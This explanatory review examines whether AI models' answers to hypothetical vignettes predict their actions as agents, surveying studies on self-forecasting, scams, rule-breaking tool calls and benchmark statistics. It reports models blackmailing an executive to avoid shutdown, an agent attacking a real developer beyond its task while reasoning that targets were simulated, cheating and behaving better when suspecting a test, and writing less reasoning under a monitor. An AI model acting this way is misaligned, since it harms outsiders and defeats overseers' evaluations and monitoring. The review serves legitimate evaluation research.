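Asking models about AI agents in general, rather than about themselves, removed much of the bias but did not make the forecasts more accurate. Based on a description alone, models' forecasts for themselves were 19 points too low on average, and their forecasts for AI agents in general were 7 points too low. The typical error, ignoring its direction, was 25 points for the self-forecasts and 27 for the general ones. On reward hacking, in which a model picks an answer it believes is wrong because it scores higher, the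 self-forecasts were only 2 points too low on average, while the general forecasts were 31 points too high.

These averages are also a little unfair to the models. Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases in which a model never misbehaved, because a correlation requires some variation. This removed five of the twelve entries in the evaluation on blackmail, leaking and letting a person die, and a forecast of 0% would have been exactly right for those five. The models in the other seven entries did misbehave, and their forecasts for themselves were 33 points too low. So "I would not" was true of some models and false of others, and the answer alone didn't show which.

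### Training a model on its own behavior

Earlier experiments had found evidence of self-knowledge in models after finetuning, which is further training on a specific set of examples. Binder and colleagues, in *Looking inward* (2025), trained models to predict properties of their own responses. The models did this better than other models trained on the same records of those responses, which Binder and colleagues interpret as privileged access to themselves. Betley and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), trained models on examples of a behavior, such as taking risky gambles, without describing it. The models trained on risky gambles then described themselves as inclined to take risks.

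These results are compatible with the poor forecasts above, because a model can detect a strong general tendency from recent training without being able to predict which situations bring out its ordinary faults. Predicting one response is also different from predicting how often a behavior occurs. Blandfort and Pawar used 30,000 examples to repeat Binder and colleagues' kind of training, in which a model is given one prompt and predicts, for instance, the second word of its response. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common answer. But the average correlation between its self-reports and its behavior in the evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

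They also trained four models to predict, from a few sample questions of one kind, how many out of 100 such questions each would answer with "yes". The researchers then tested whether each model could predict its bias toward saying yes on 40 categories of questions left out of the training. This bias is how much more often a model affirms a behavior when "yes" is the affirming answer than when "no" is.

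| Model | Forecasts and behavior before training | New forecasts and new behavior | New forecasts and old behavior | Average change in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

Training made all four models better at predicting themselves, but it also changed the behavior they were predicting. Qwen learned to describe its old behavior almost perfectly, but by then it behaved somewhat differently. A researcher who checked its forecasts against the original records would overestimate how well it predicts its current behavior. Training it again on the new behavior could change that behavior too.

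Blandfort and Pawar give Llama as the example of a model that partly describes its earlier behavior, but by their figures Qwen is a better example. Llama's behavior changed most, and its forecasts matched the new behavior much more closely than the old. Learning to describe itself in a certain way may also have pushed Llama to behave that way.

A change in behavior can also make a model's self-knowledge seem to improve by making the model more typical, and so easier to predict from other models. On the discrimination evaluation, training raised the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior by 0.22. But other models' average behavior also became a better predictor of Llama's, by 0.13, so only the remaining 0.09 could be new self-knowledge. Gains on the other evaluations were inconsistent, so training a model on one kind of behavior doesn't make its statements about other kinds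 trustworthy.

### How alike people and models are

People and models both forecast their own behavior more flatteringly than that of others, and outsiders could predict it about as well as they could. In the voting study, the outsiders were strangers who knew five things about the person, all supplied by that person. Other models' answers contained nothing about the target model, yet they predicted its behavior as well as its own answers did. Unlike people's statements about themselves, the models' contained very little information about the individual.

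Asking for a forecast of others' behavior also helps models less than it helps people. In the generosity studies, it brought people's forecasts much closer to the actual rate. With models, it reduced the average bias but left the typical error about the same size.

People and models probably also make these errors for different reasons. Dunning argues that people know how circumstances constrain others but think their own actions follow from their intentions. They could correct for this by remembering what they did last time. A model normally has no memory of its earlier conversations with other users, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that its self-description comes from text about AI assistants in general. Giving the model the missing record raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but anyone with that record can give it to a different model and get a forecast at least as good.

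## Why do answers and actions differ?

Pochampally says DelegationBench can't show why models asked for permission less often when they had to act, because the task differed from the judging question in several ways. Most comparisons of stated and actual choices have this problem. To find a cause, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same, which they have done for only some of the likely causes.

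### The same facts, asked and acting

The simplest explanation would be that a model knows less when it acts than when it answers a question. An incident in July 2026 gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) a way to test this. During a test of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test, and described the people it was targeting as simulated.

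Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the model from a summary of its work up to the attack. They expanded the summary with as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated responses from its tools, or asked it about the developer and the limits of its task.

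With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models tested this way often continued the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

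Answers and actions can differ even when the model has the same information in both cases. But a question, unlike a task, directs the model's attention to the danger and gives it no job to finish.

### Cueing

People who are asked about a danger learn that there may be one. Parsons and colleagues measured this effect in the role-play experiment mentioned earlier. All participants managed the same emails on behalf of an invented person, but only half knew that the study was about phishing. Those who knew judged the emails better and took longer to decide. Knowing the subject apparently made them check more carefully, using skills they already had. They didn't simply become more suspicious of everything, as people in Kenya did after reading fraud tips.

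This is good evidence that cueing matters, because both groups had the same emails and role-play. But it probably understates the full effect, because even the uninformed participants knew they were in a study and had nothing to do but deal with emails.

For models, the cleanest experiment is ScamWorld's one-sentence warning, which nearly eliminated deception in the three agents that received it. Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar in their much more extreme case. After adding all 16 pieces of information, they also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, and the model then attacked in 3 of 25 runs instead of all of them. Facts from which the model could have worked out that it should stop had no visible effect, while an instruction to stop had a large one. (Three attacks in 25 runs is still a lot for an explicit prohibition.)

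*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons why a model might know something without acting on it. The model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it unprompted, or may have knowledge that isn't connected to how it chooses actions. The examples concern theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. A classic test describes someone who leaves the room while another person moves their belongings, then asks where the first person will look. If the story changes so that the first person sees the move, models can still answer as if that person hadn't seen it. This suggests that a model may use some knowledge only when the text looks like a familiar test problem. If so, it might use what it knows about scams when asked "is this website a scam?", which looks like a test problem, but not when asked to book a rental apartment.

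### Missing consequences

Economists try to reduce hypothetical bias by giving answers real consequences. The best security experiment on real stakes is *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007). Schechter and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to carry out ordinary online banking tasks. Some played a role with an invented account, while others used their own accounts and passwords. The researchers gave a stronger sign at each login that the connection was unsafe, first removing the browser's security indicators, then removing the personal image the bank showed each customer, and finally replacing the login page with a warning.

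People playing a role behaved significantly less securely than people using their own passwords, but real stakes didn't make people careful in general. Nobody in any group withheld their password when the security indicators disappeared, and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still entered theirs when the image was missing. Most of the difference must therefore have come from the final warning. That warning was hard to overlook, and stakes can affect how people respond to a danger only if they notice it.

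Role-playing made people less careful, while knowing that the study was about phishing made them more careful. Many phishing studies combine the two, so they could get the right average only because the effects cancel out. In questionnaires, people generally claim to be safer than they are because they want to protect their image. Role-playing has the opposite effect, since people logging in to an invented account mostly want to finish the task.

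Since a model has no money to lose, researchers can only change what it believes about the consequences for others. In ScamWorld, telling agents that their payments were real barely changed how often they were deceived. The additions to Mythos 5's summary, a stronger version of the same manipulation, changed what the model said about the consequences but not what it did. For Mythos 5 at least, describing higher stakes widened the gap between answers and actions.

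A model that answers in text also can't act, and this may matter more than the stakes. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the same models with and without working tools, under the same prompts and rules. Some models that followed every rule in text took high-risk actions once they had tools. This is good evidence that access to tools was the cause, though only in one simulated domain. External safeguards sometimes prevented harm while the models kept trying to break the rules, so an evaluator who looked only at the outcome would have missed the attempts.

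### Attention taken by the main task

Most people who open a phishing email are trying to do something other than look for scams. This plausibly explains why behavior differs from results on detection tests, but the human evidence for it is mostly indirect. A direct test would randomly give some employees more work on the day a simulated phishing email arrives, and ask a comparable group what they would do with the email. No one seems to have run such an experiment.

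The evidence from models is also indirect. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the runs where models continued the attack for any reasoning about harm to real people. Depending on the model, they found some in 11% to 57% of those runs. In the rest, the models may have had the relevant facts without considering what they meant. But inattention can't explain the runs in which a model considered the harm and then went ahead.

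In those runs, the models often said that their targets were simulated, and Mythos 5 gave especially poor reasons for saying so. For example, it treated instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project as evidence that the developer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning. If the mistakes came only from distraction, some should have supported the opposite conclusion.

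#### Time to think

If a model acts badly because it acts without first using the information it has, reasoning beforehand should help. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using a small model, gpt-oss-20b, in a simple game. The model moves around a 9 × 9 grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, with the whole grid visible at every step.

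The researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate where the model "believed" it was. They also estimated from the model's choices how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap is then

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

where both expectations use the model's estimated belief. If moving right is worth 2 on average and the model goes up, which is worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5. A large gap means that the model acted against its own apparent beliefs and preferences.

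Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.27 after the model had reasoned. The estimate of the model's position became less certain during the reasoning, so the improvement in its moves apparently didn't come from a clearer idea of where it was. Okcu and colleagues give three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

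The figures for the gap are rough. The estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, while random guessing among four directions would predict about 25%. So the "before" figure depends on preferences the researchers could barely detect. They also fitted the values separately for the two stages.

A simpler result from the same study is easier to trust. Okcu and colleagues tracked which move the model would make at each point in its reasoning, and separately asked it about its surroundings. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether the model described its surroundings correctly. This shows that a model can change its choice of action without correcting a mistake about the facts. The study tested only one model, in a game with no safety risks, so it doesn't show how often this happens in an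 agent that handles money.

### Judgments that don't control actions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the same separation between answers and actions, using actions that break a rule, in *Says Block, Still Acts*. Each scenario gave the model a user's task, some facts and a set of tools. In one version, the model judged a proposed action by answering "allow" or "block". In the other, it chose the next action from a list of tool calls. The important cases were those where the action was possible but the rules forbade it.

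Both versions contained the same facts and offered fixed options, so neither the facts nor the use of fixed options can explain a difference between them. No tool ran in either version. Chen and colleagues measured preference by the probability the model assigned to the forbidden call compared with the alternatives.

| Model | Answered "block" but preferred the forbidden action (of 60) | How well a probe recognized forbidden actions while the model was choosing | Effect of the "judgment" push on the choice, as a share of the "action" push |
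|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 16 | 88% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60 | 84% | 3.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 35 | 76% | 1.0% |

Gemma judged all 60 actions correctly but preferred the forbidden one every time. This result is more extreme than in most tests of agents, perhaps because the forbidden call was often the obvious way to finish the task.

The third column tests whether the model still has information about the rule when it has to choose an action. Chen and colleagues trained a probe to separate permitted from forbidden actions using the model's internal activity while it was judging them. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the model's activity while it was choosing. Each percentage is the chance that the probe would rate a random forbidden action as more dangerous than a random permitted one, where guessing gives 50%. The percentages come from each model's best-performing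 layer, so they are somewhat optimistic, but they suggest that much of the information was still there.

The last column shows whether the information affects the model's choice. The researchers found one change to the model's internal activity that reliably pushed its judgment toward "block", and another that pushed its choice away from the forbidden action. When they applied both while the model was choosing, the first had only a few percent of the second's effect, and at some layers it pushed the choice in the wrong direction. The model's judgment and its choice therefore depended mostly on different internal activity.

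Written text had a much stronger effect. When the researchers put a "block" verdict into the prompt, all three models' preferences shifted strongly away from the forbidden action. In one experiment with Mistral, replacing the internal state behind the verdict hardly affected the later choice unless the written verdict changed too. Okcu and colleagues found a similar contrast in their grid game. Adding one sentence that recommended the model's second choice usually made the model switch, even when it was fairly confident, but targeted edits to its internal activity redirected its choice no more often than random edits did.

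These experiments help explain why, in Tang and colleagues' study of risk knowledge, it worked well to have a second copy of a model review each action. The review turns a judgment into text that the acting model has to read. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also finds that most failures happen after recognition, when models register that they need a tool but don't use it. All of this research needs access to a model's internal activity, and Chen and colleagues used mid-sized models, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

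Judging and acting may be similarly separate in people, but researchers can't show this with a comparable experiment because they can't edit one internal state in a person without changing others.

### A ready-made list of options

A vignette often lists the possible responses, usually including the safe one, whereas an agent has to think of the safe response unaided. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) had models answer otherwise identical questions with and without a list of answers. Models looked safer without the list on two safety tests, although the list should have made them look safer. Without it, their scores rose by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 on a test of sycophancy, but fell by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge.

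Even these differences may not come from the list of options, because a program extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice answers, while an AI model graded the free-form ones. Gringras attributes the gap to the whole method of measurement, not to a change in how safe the models are. Using keywords instead of an AI grader to detect refusals would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

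The main part of the study tests whether the software around a model affects its answers. Six models took four safety tests directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent or combines several copies of it. The average score changed by less than one percentage point under each of two scaffolds, one in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting and one in which several copies work together. So putting a model inside agent software doesn't change much if it still receives the same question. DelegationBench and ScamWorld replaced the question with a task, which may be why they found larger differences.

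The third scaffold splits each question into parts for separate copies of the model, then combines their answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), and Gringras noticed that it usually dropped the answer options. The effect varied by model. On the sycophancy test, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer comparing these two models could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether they used the scaffold.

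A list of possible responses probably affects people's answers too. "Call the bank on the number printed on your card" is easy to choose from a list but harder to think of during a phone call. No experiment seems to have tested this by describing the same scam to two groups, giving only one group a list, and comparing both groups' answers with what people do when the scam really arrives.

### The wish to look good

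People want to look good, which gives them a reason to describe themselves as careful, generous and fair. The wildlife campaign experiment comes closest to isolating this motive, since people overstated only the choice that made them look generous. A similar experiment is missing for scams. Researchers would need to compare how people say they would respond to a scam when they answer anonymously and when they answer in front of someone whose opinion they care about.

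A model's developer may have trained it to give answers that people approve of, even though the model has no reputation to protect in the ordinary sense. If this training affected words more than actions, a model might object to a request and carry it out anyway. *Lumen-bench* (2026) reports on 16,822 cases in which a model responded to a test request with a substantive tool call. In 8.6% of them, the model refused or raised an ethical objection but also took a harmful action, and in 86% it simply complied.

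Polite words that contradict harmful actions therefore seem to be a minor part of the problem for most models. Two Llama models produced about half of the contradictory cases. The share was 50% for Llama 4 Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1. But the benchmark doesn't show what the models that complied would have said if asked beforehand, so it can't rule out that their answers to a vignette would have been more flattering than their behavior.

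Telling a model that it has an audience is a more direct test. The Chinese technology news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching. This shows that an audience can change what a model writes, but not that it makes the model describe itself more flatteringly.

### Suspicion of being tested

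An agentic evaluation is meant to show how a model acts, not just how it answers questions. But a model that suspects a test may treat the emails, payments and people as hypothetical. The evaluation would then differ from a written vignette only in being longer and giving the model tools.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions a model might have, which should have opposite effects. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may go ahead with a harmful action because nobody can get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks someone is testing its conduct may behave well because of the test, which would make it look safer than it is. Role-play and cueing had similarly opposite effects on people.

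#### Blackmail, real or not

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known evidence on this question. In a simulated company, a model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive backed down. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test.

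Believing in the situation may not be what raised the rate of blackmail by nearly 50 points, because the researchers didn't control what the model believed in each run. The model formed that belief in the same reasoning that led to its decision. Cautious reasoning might lead it both to notice how contrived the story was and to reject blackmail, even if the first had no influence on the second. The model may also have described the situation to fit what it was already inclined to do.

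Mythos 5 appears to have done the latter. As its task went on, it wrote more often that the developer was simulated, although it had no new evidence for this. If a model's plans can shape what it writes about whether a situation is real, comparing runs by what the model wrote can't show how much its beliefs affect its actions. What a model writes may also differ from what it represents internally.

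#### Telling a model that it is in a test

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the prompt themselves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this in a simulated environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%.

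This is causal evidence, because the line was the only difference, but it comes from a single environment and peralice calls the work tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have been somewhat suspicious without the line, so its rate in real use could be above 34%. It also cheated in another task that contained an exploitable flaw but wasn't designed as a trap. peralice's impression is that the model had become much better at avoiding recognizable traps without becoming much more honest elsewhere.

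#### How common suspicion is

In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. But a model can consider this possibility without believing it, and believe it without behaving differently. In ScamWorld, leaving out every run that mentioned an evaluation changed the results only modestly.

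Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. In 43% of the transcripts from the company's automated behavioral audit of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct a model's safety score for its suspicion.

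#### Comparing vignettes with agentic tests

A model's answers to vignettes may match its actions in an agentic test only because it recognized both as tests. Suppose Fable 5.2 had said in a vignette that it would cheat 7% of the time. That answer would match its cheating rate in the runs with the extra line and be far below its rate in the runs without it, but neither comparison would include the model's behavior in real use.

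A mismatch between a model's reassuring answers and its actions is harder to dismiss. If models behave better in agentic tests when they suspect they are being tested, the true gap is larger than the measured one. The tests would exaggerate the gap if a model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing its targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

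Suspicion distorts rankings of models most, because some models suspect a test much more often than others. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and wondered in only 2% whether the challenge was a test of its conduct. Later Anthropic models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect such a test. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement comes from safer models and how much from models better at recognizing tests.

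A model's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a problem when predicting the effect of a single detail, such as a deadline or a payment request. If the model is equally suspicious of the task with and without that detail, comparing its behavior in the two versions can still show whether the detail makes it act differently. The comparison fails when the detail itself makes the task look more like a test, as a conspicuous countdown timer on a scam website might.

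## How can one check whether a vignette evaluation predicts behavior?

The direct way to check is to give the same models the same situations as tasks and compare the results. Most developers of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) do not do anything like this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published up to 2024. Of these, 53% offered some evidence that they measure what they are supposed to measure, which is called construct validity. Only 31% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores.

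An easier check is whether a new test ranks models in the same order as an older test of the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks often fail this check. For example, rankings from different tests of refusal often correlated only weakly. This may be partly because "refusal" covers several different things.

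Two vignette evaluations may agree simply because both are vignettes. In the same study, a shared answer and scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. For example, the model rankings from one multiple-choice test of refusal were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with free-form answers. A test can also measure something other than its subject. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, probably because the right answer is often "can't tell" and a model can miss that by reasoning badly. A vignette about scams could likewise measure mostly careful reading.

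### A validation study

Suppose a company wants to know whether vignettes predict when a shopping agent will pay a scammer, and whether it matters if the money goes to a private individual rather than a business.

The company should build the tasks first and write the vignettes from them, because tasks based on vignettes would probably be unrealistically tidy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that a vignette states the important facts in a few sentences, while an agent has to pick them out of everything else it receives. In their example, the vignette tells a model that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. An agent would get the same news in an email, surrounded by lunch plans and a fire safety policy.

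To help explain any gap between the model's answers and its behavior, the company could also give it the full record of a task up to the payment and ask what it would do next. If these answers differ from those to the short vignette, summarizing the task affects the answers, and if they differ from what the model does in the task, being asked instead of acting makes a difference. Pochampally proposes a similar follow-up to DelegationBench that would separately vary whether the model sees a proposed action, how it has to answer and whether the prompt mentions permission.

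Next, the company writes 40 scam errands, each in two versions that differ only in who receives the money. Changing only one thing is hard. Pochampally reviewed DelegationBench's 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility and found that 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. In the full set, higher stakes lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of choosing to act by 42 percentage points, and no model's rate by more than 65. In the pairs that changed nothing else, higher stakes lowered Sol's rate by only 12 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by 100. Someone who didn't write the scenarios should therefore check every pair before the company tests any model on it.

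The company also needs harmless controls, say 20 honest errands, just as a phishing test needs genuine emails. These should also come in both versions, so that a private payee doesn't give the scam away. Controls help only if handling them correctly counts enough towards the score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it doesn't, in R-Judge, a test in which models label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although all five could partly tell safe from unsafe. Averaging the accuracy on safe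 and unsafe records would give the program 50%, the same as guessing.

With 120 scenario versions, two forms, five runs of each and ten models, the study needs 12,000 runs. Repeated runs show how consistent a model is in one situation, but they can't replace testing it in different situations. Suppose a model pays in half of all cases, and its chance of paying varies between situations with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 200 runs, the standard error of its average rate is 5.5 points if 40 situations are run five times each and 3.5 points if 200 situations are run once each.

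Finally, the company has to choose its scoring rule before it sees any results. In DelegationBench, 59% of the calls to the proposed tool passed under a strict rule that required every detail of the call to match. Under a more lenient rule, written after Pochampally had seen the data, 89% passed, and two human reviewers estimated that 94% and 96% of calls carried out the intended action. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the results could make the gap between judging and acting look larger or smaller.

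### Three comparisons

The same 12,000 runs answer the questions about level, ranking and effect, but with very different precision.

| Question | Comparison | Precision depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Level: how often does this model pay scammers? | One model's average rate in vignettes and in tasks | Number of situations |
| Ranking: which models pay more often? | The order of the models in vignettes and in tasks | Number of models |
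| Effect: does a private payee change the rate? | The difference between matched versions, in vignettes and in tasks | Number of matched pairs |

None of these comparisons is the one that evaluators usually make, which is how often a model's answers agree with people's. Pochampally wrote a three-line program that looks for risky words and phrases about missing information. It agreed with the human labels more often than eight of the ten models did, yet it changed its decision in only 9 of 48 matched pairs. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a model responds to the details that should matter. (Pochampally wrote the program after looking at the scenarios, as a deliberate counterexample.)

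A test can also be good at measuring an effect but bad at ranking those who take it. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains why, using psychology tasks such as the Stroop task. In that task, people name the color a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word spells a different color. Nearly everybody shows this effect to a similar degree, so the effect replicates dependably, but it is hard to rank people by it.

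The same could happen with payees. Suppose a private payee lowers the payment rate by 10 points on average, models' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points. Then only 2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2 of the measured variation between models reflects real differences. The company could be confident that a private payee lowers the payment rate on average and still have little idea which model it affects most.

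### How many models a ranking needs

That share is called reliability. A researcher can estimate it by splitting the situations into two random halves and checking whether both halves rank the models alike. Low reliability weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of vignettes × reliability of tasks)

If the true correlation between vignettes and tasks is 0.5 and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √0.48 = 0.35. A weak observed correlation may therefore be partly due to tests that are too short to be reliable.

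Dividing 0.35 by √0.48 recovers the 0.5, but this correction is unstable in practice. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80 produced corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, adds that the usual confidence interval for a corrected value is too narrow because it treats the reliabilities as known exactly. Testing more situations is safer. Tripling the number of tasks would raise their reliability from 0.6 to about 0.82, and the expected correlation from 0.35 to 0.40.

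Having few models is a bigger problem than having short tests. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r across n models is

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

where artanh stretches the scale near −1 and 1, and tanh reverses the stretching.

| Correlation across models | Models | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 | 0.35 | −0.36 to 0.80 |
| The same with three times as many tasks | 10 | 0.40 | −0.31 to 0.82 |
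| DelegationBench, choosing "act" and calling the tool | 10 | −0.49 | −0.86 to 0.20 |
| ScamWorld, recognizing scams and being deceived | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.89 |

For DelegationBench, useful vignettes would give a positive correlation. The interval makes a strong positive correlation unlikely, but it doesn't show that models that sound more cautious act less cautiously. For ScamWorld, a useful test would give a negative correlation, and the interval runs from a strong negative correlation to a stronger positive one.

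The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula is only approximate for ranks and for so few models. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives a version that produces wider intervals, and with it the DelegationBench interval runs from −0.87 to 0.24. DelegationBench's ten models also come from only five families, and models from one developer tend to resemble each other.

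Wang and colleagues found that a correlation across a few models can disappear when more are added. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognizing safe records in R-Judge seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks in another benchmark, AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

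With ten models, only correlations stronger than about 0.63 have a confidence interval that excludes zero. Among eight of DelegationBench's models, the correlation for asking permission is 0.74, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.95. That interval barely excludes zero, and does so only because the calculation leaves out the two models that fit worst. Researchers would need about 62 models to detect an observed correlation of 0.35 four times out of five, and 29 to detect one of 0.5. So current studies can rarely show whether vignettes rank models well. A developer choosing among three models doesn't need to know this, because it can run all three as agents.

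### Zero failures

When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna directly, it called none of ScamWorld's 53 legitimate websites a scam. If its true false alarm rate were p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent trials would be (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Luna's result is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3/53, or 57 false alarms per 1,000 legitimate websites.

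By the same rule, a company needs 300 runs without a failure to conclude that an agent's failure rate is probably below 1%, and 3,000 for below 0.1%. At 0.1%, an agent that makes 100,000 payments a year would still make up to 100 bad ones. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for drug trials with more than 30 patients, also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For agents, that means checking the record of what they did as well as their final messages.

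Repeated runs of the same situation can make a result of zero failures look stronger than it is. Pochampally tested three models on 17 decisions from a simulated shop, with 68 calls per model, and saw no unauthorized actions. The upper limit on each model's rate of unauthorized actions is about 4% if all 68 calls were independent, but about 16% if a model always responds to a given decision in the same way, because there are then only 17 independent trials.

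The rule also applies only to the kind of trial that was run, so three thousand vignettes without a failure put an upper bound only on the failure rate in vignettes. To draw any conclusion about tasks, the company needs to know how failures in vignettes relate to failures in tasks.

### Correcting the answers

Economists often estimate that relationship by fitting one model to stated and observed choices together. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) does this for travel, following a method that Ben-Akiva and Morikawa published in 1990. The model assumes that people have the same tastes in both settings and that, as in the steak example, a difference in randomness multiplies every part of an option's appeal by the same number, μ:

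stated appeal of an option = μ × its actual appeal

Suppose each minute of travel lowers an option's appeal by 0.05 in the survey and each dollar lowers it by 0.10, while the figures from real trips are 0.10 and 0.20. The survey figures are half the real ones, so μ is 0.5, and researchers can use the survey to study options that the data on real trips don't cover. The Canadian study's surveys, for example, included e-scooters and shared electric bikes, which its data on real trips lacked. If something lowered the appeal of scooters by 0.3 in the survey, the model would predict a loss of 0.6 in reality.

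This works only if the survey distorts everything by the same factor. If people exaggerate their interest in scooters in particular, there are no real scooter trips to check their answers against.

Evaluators of AI models could fit a similar correction. Suppose a model says it would pay in 5% of one group of vignettes and pays in 20% of the matching tasks, while in another group the figures are 20% and 50%. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), a straight line through these two points is

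observed = 1.23 + 0.89 × stated

For a new vignette where the model says it would pay 10% of the time, the line predicts that it will pay in about 33% of tasks.

To use this correction in a new setting, the company has to assume that a stated 10% corresponds to the same observed rate there. ScamWorld gives a reason to doubt this, since agents went ahead far more often with payments than with requests for passwords or card details, even though they recognized nearly all the scams when asked. A correction fitted to payments would probably predict far too many stolen passwords. The company can test the assumption by fitting the line to all but one type of scam and then predicting the observed rate for that type. Leaving out random vignettes is a weaker test, because scams of the same type would remain in the data used to fit the line.

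Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use people's stated choices to sort them into types, then compare what people of the same type did. They don't assume that the stated choices are accurate, or even wrong in a consistent way.

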